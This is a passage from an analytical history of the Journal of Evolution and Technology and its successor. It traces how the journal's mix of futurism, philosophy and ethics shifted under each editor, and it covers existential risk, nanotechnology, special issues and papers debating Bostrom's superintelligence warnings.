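| 1–5 (1998–1999) | Bostrom, then Hanson | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6–13 (2001–2003) | Walker | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 14–16 (2005–2007) | Hughes | 5 | 11 | 6 | 22 |
| 17–19 (2008) | Blackford, with inherited papers | 1 | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| 20–29 (2008–2019) | Blackford | 12 | 42 | 34 | 88 |
| 31–36, one issue from each (2021–2026) | Walker | 1 | 5 | 21 | 27 |

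Many articles could go in more than one group. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" counts as futurism because it analyses possible disasters, but it also gives advice on policy. Six articles from a 2014 issue on nonhuman personhood count as philosophy, and moving them to ethics would put ethics ahead of philosophy for volumes 20 to 29. The decline of futurism is much more certain. Futurism accounts for 12 of the first 18 articles but only 18 of the 141 in volumes 14 to 29, and adding twenty borderline articles would raise the later share to just over a quarter.

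An editor only partly controls this mix. Blackford explained in 2014 that regular issues came from whatever authors submitted, whereas special issues could come from a conference or a call for papers on a set topic. Special issues are therefore better evidence of a deliberate choice, though the choice was often a guest editor's. There is no known list of the papers any of the editors rejected, so it is hard to tell whether what they published reflects their taste or what was submitted.

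### The first five volumes

In a March 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that cheap computers would have the processing power of a human brain in the 2020s. He estimated how much computing a robot needs to do the work of the retina, scaled that figure up to the whole brain, and then extended past trends in the price of computing. In June, Hanson argued that new technology could make economic growth explode only if it raised the returns on almost every kind of investment, including the worst, so a breakthrough in one industry would not be enough.

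The next three volumes in the list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology are just as varied. Scot Badger's survey on familiarity with cryonics and attitudes to it received 517 responses. John Hickman wrote about the political economy of very large space projects. Anders Sandberg worked out how physics would limit "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers in which signals would take a long time to cross and waste heat would be hard to remove.

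Hanson was already editor when Badger's survey appeared in December 1998, and may still have been editor a year later. He wanted subjects that academics could study with their own tools, and a survey, a study in political economy and a paper on physics fit that aim. But the two papers Bostrom published as editor were of the same kind, and five articles are too few to show whether the two editors chose differently. None of the five is mainly about whether the changes it describes would be good.

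### Walker's first term and "Existential Risks"

The journal published thirteen articles between the end of the gap in July 2001 and October 2003. Five of them appeared in the October 2003 issue, the first with more than one article. Walker probably edited that issue, but the last firm evidence that he was editor is from six months earlier.

The papers covered a wider range of topics than before. Hanson offered advice on how to live if the world might be a computer simulation. The lawyer and bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn wrote about how biotechnology might change who counts as a legal person, and Andy Miah wrote about "cyborg athletes". In "Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy", Walker argued that if the great problems of philosophy are too hard for humans, we could try to create more capable philosophers instead of lowering philosophy's ambitions.

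Engineering remained prominent. Besides the artificial blood system by Freitas and Phoenix, the journal published Phoenix's design for a "primitive nanofactory", a machine for building products out of molecules. On its website, the journal described its field as "future science and philosophy" (Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2003). This is a fair summary of these volumes, though they also covered ethics, which the description did not yet mention.

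The best-known paper from this term is Bostrom's "Existential Risks" of March 2002. He defines existential risks to include both extinction and disasters that leave survivors but permanently and drastically limit their potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Bostrom mainly argued that these risks need a different approach from other dangers. People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and unsafe machines largely by trial and error, but nobody could learn from a mistake that ended humanity, so we would have to foresee and prevent even the first such disaster. He thought the most serious risks would come from future technologies, including molecular nanotechnology, engineered diseases and badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He considered it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though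 he called this a subjective opinion. Where possible, he wanted people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

The paper supports the claim that the journal could publish serious work on subjects others avoided, since existential risk later became a research field with its own institutes. It also shows that a transhumanist journal would publish a warning about some of the technologies transhumanists hoped for.

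Bostrom's paper on existential risks is weaker evidence of Walker's influence. Bostrom had founded the journal and was still advising it, so he could have sent the paper there under almost any editor. The journal also did not become the centre of the new field. The phrase "existential risks" next appears in a title on its contents list in September 2016, in a paper by Vojin Rakić and Milan Ćirković about reducing the risks through voluntary moral enhancement.

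### Hughes's volumes and the papers Blackford inherited

Volumes 14 to 16 came out between April 2005 and June 2007. Hughes was probably editor for all three, though Walker may have accepted some of the earliest papers. The journal had mostly published forecasts until then, but volume 14 opened with a history of the journal's own ideas, Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought*. The paper begins with the ancient human desire for new capacities and gives prehistoric burials as early evidence of people's distress at death.

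The turn to philosophy in these volumes comes largely from one special issue, published in August 2005, which contained seven articles on religion and transhumanism, including Christian attitudes to life extension. Campbell and Walker (2005) introduced the issue in *Religion and Transhumanism* as a conversation between transhumanism and faith, so they probably assembled it. Without those seven articles, Hughes's volumes contain five articles on futurism, four on philosophy and six on ethics and policy. The previous editor may therefore have done more than Hughes to change the balance.

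Counting articles also understates the amount of technical work. Freitas's two papers in these volumes fill 149 of roughly 500 pages. One is about microscopic robots that would digest germs in the blood. The other, about microscopic robots that would replace chromosomes inside cells, takes up more than half of volume 16.

The same volume has the debate between Hanson and Hughes, with contributions from three other people, about Hanson's 1994 essay "The Crack of a Future Dawn". In the essay, Hanson predicted that if people could copy human minds into computers, cheap copies would compete for work and drive wages down towards the cost of keeping a copy running. The debate combined the forecasting of the early volumes with the social policy that interested Hughes. Other articles were closer to ordinary bioethics, including one on the risks of transplanting animal organs into people and one on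 rights in genetic data.

The three volumes of 2008 are harder to assign to one editor. In 2015 Blackford described the issue then starting as the fourteenth under his editorship. Counting back through the contents list makes volume 17 his first, and it began in January 2008, the month he was appointed. He can hardly have found, reviewed and accepted its first two articles within that month, and according to the IEET he was clearing the backlog he had inherited throughout 2008.

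Volume 18, published in May, was largely Hughes's work. It grew out of a 2006 conference at Stanford on human enhancement and human rights, and Hughes wrote the introduction. Its fifteen articles account for most of the ethics in the 2008 row of the table. Some were by critics of enhancement, including "Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement", by Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff. Sky Marsen introduced volume 19, which contained ten short pieces by writers including Bostrom and the novelist Cory Doctorow. Blackford saw all three volumes through to publication, but they are poor evidence of what he wanted the journal to become.

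### Blackford's special issues

Volume 20, which opened in December 2008, is a better starting point for Blackford, although some of its papers may also have come from the backlog. Its first two articles were Eric Steinhart's study of transhumanism and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and Colin Farrelly's thought experiment in dialogue form.

The Nietzsche issue of 2010 grew out of an article Sorgner had submitted, which appeared in March 2009. Bostrom had written in his history that transhumanism had only superficial similarities to Nietzsche's idea of the overhuman, a being who would surpass humanity. Sorgner argued that the similarities were fundamental, and More, Michael Hauskeller and Bill Hibbard responded to him. Blackford turned the paper into a debate that ran for more than a year, writing the issue's editorial and giving Sorgner an article in the following issue.

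Blackford wrote the editorial for the issue on minds and machines, and Glenn wrote the afterword. The issue includes two opposing articles on mind uploading, printed side by side. Agar argued that uploading would be an irrational gamble, because the copy might not be conscious and the original person would be dead. Walker accepted that the upload would not strictly be the same individual, but argued that it would preserve the type of person and that this could be worth the loss. Publishing them together fits Blackford's stated wish to expose radical ideas to criticism.

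The two special issues of 2014 reflect other people's interests more directly. Blackford thanked his guest editors in 2015 without naming them, so the introductions are the best guide to who assembled each issue. Hughes introduced the issue on technological unemployment and the basic income guarantee, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Its topics included the history of the proposal, automation in Italy and the future of sex work.

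George Dvorsky introduced the issue on nonhuman personhood. He had written in the 2008 conference volume about using biotechnology to enhance animals' abilities. Its eight articles covered robots and legendary artificial beings as well as animals, and Karen Davis criticised the use of "personhood" in animal advocacy as elitist. Blackford, as editor-in-chief, must have agreed to both themes, but Hughes and Dvorsky probably had more say over the contents.

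The special issues also explain the peak in the journal's output. These figures for Blackford's later volumes come from the journal's contents list.

| Volume | Year | All items | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2013 | 8 | 6 |
| 24 | 2014 | 27 | 22 |
| 25 | 2015 | 13 | 10 |
| 26 | 2016 | 13 | 12 |
| 27 | 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 28 | 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 29 | 2019 | 4 | 3 |

Eighteen of the 27 items published in 2014 appeared in the two special issues. The one regular issue had nine, about as many as the journal published in all of 2013. The list has no special issues after 2014, so the journal then depended on individual submissions.

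The list ends in November 2019. The relaunched journal's first issue, from December 2021, is in volume 31, so volume 30 would have covered 2020. No known source lists anything published in volume 30.

### The papers on superintelligence

Between December 2015 and February 2016 the journal published three papers on superintelligence, two by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and one by Agar. All three criticized *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom, the journal's founder, warned that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that would destroy humanity.

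Goertzel's first paper, "Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials", reviewed the arguments of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and found their fears overstated. In the second, he proposed that an AI which learns human values through experience, while its intelligence is growing towards the human level, will probably adopt those values sincerely. He also proposed that if such an AI then repeatedly improves itself, it will end up in roughly the same place as humans who gradually enhance their own intelligence. If both theses are right, people should raise AIs somewhat as they raise children. Goertzel admitted that he had not proved either thesis, but considered them more relevant to real AI than the assumptions behind Bostrom's warning.

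Agar's "Don't Worry about Superintelligence" reached a similar conclusion without predicting how an AI would acquire its values. Agar divided unsolved problems into those we can reasonably expect to solve and those we cannot, and put unfriendly superintelligence in the first group. He accepted that some danger would remain, but thought that fear of a very unlikely disaster should not delay the benefits of AI.

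Agar's argument depends on his reason for expecting a solution. Success with earlier technologies is weak support, because people could usually correct their mistakes, and Bostrom had argued in 2002 that existential risks may not allow this. Goertzel's theses would give Agar a better reason for confidence if they were true, but they are predictions about machines that did not yet exist. Agar was the critic of radical enhancement, yet he was calm about superintelligence, which alarmed the transhumanist Bostrom.

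These papers appeared in regular issues, and there is no sign that Blackford asked for them. The February papers had probably been waiting since the summer, because the journal closed to submissions in 2015. The subject was fashionable after Bostrom's book, but the journal had covered it earlier, in a 2012 article by Goertzel and Joel Pitt on nine ways to make AI friendlier to people. In 2017 it published a paper by Joseph Corabi, who suggested that a superintelligent machine might become paralysed by philosophical doubts about whether it knew anything.

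### Walker's second term

The first issue of the relaunched journal was about radical person engineering. It had a guest editor from the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 31 No. 1 (2021)* (2021). One of its four articles was on how to regulate human enhancement, and another was on whether people should respect "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. Blackford wrote a third, "Destiny and Desire", on how to think about radical enhancement.

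The special issue of March 2025 returned to existential risk. It followed a conference in Montenegro in May 2024. Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025) explain in their introduction, *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*, that the journal offered participants the chance to publish their papers. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 35 No. 2 (2025)* (2025) lists six guest editors, including Rakić, Agar and the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. Walker or his colleagues chose to make the offer, but the conference organisers had already chosen the theme and speakers.

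In the introduction, Singer and colleagues repeated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of becoming extinct within a hundred years. But Ord's figure in *The Precipice* (2020) was for existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse with survivors. Bostrom had distinguished extinction from existential catastrophe in the same journal 23 years earlier.

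Most of the articles were about ethics. The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Special issue of JEET* lists articles by Hughes on falling birth rates and concern for future generations, by Sandberg on the virtues a civilisation needs, and by Agar again on superintelligence, this time with Murilo Vilaça. Alice Cavolo wrote about the harm of treating ethical problems such as the artificial placenta as existential threats.

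The regular issues have the same emphasis, though no guest editor set their themes. In the four sampled, ten of the fourteen articles are on ethics and policy. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 33 No. 1 (2023)* (2024) includes an article on the right to withdraw from experiments in people's living spaces and another on designing software to protect privacy. Both concern technologies already in use, which had been a minor subject in the early volumes. The new title and scope probably encouraged such papers, but technology ethics was also growing elsewhere, so Walker may have received more of them regardless of his preferences.

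The articles on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, show the influence of fashion more clearly. One article title in the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 34 No. 1 (2024)* is a question about whether ChatGPT is "full of bullshit". The first issue of 2026 has an article on academic publishing in the age of ChatGPT and a policy paper on AI-assisted surgery.

Book reviews have become much more common. The four regular issues contain nineteen book reviews and fourteen research articles, whereas volumes 23 to 29 had eleven reviews of books and films and 59 articles. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 32 No. 1 (2022)* alone has seven reviews, of books on topics ranging from working with AI to posthuman art. An editor has more control over reviews than over articles because a journal can choose a book and invite someone to review it, though reviewers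 can also propose books.

Articles on the older topics still appear, but in smaller numbers. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 33 No. 2 (2023)* (2024) includes one on how biotechnology might affect the cycles of civilisation. In 2024 Angela Thornton and colleagues examined what the public thinks of mind uploading, a question similar to the one Badger asked about cryonics in 1998.
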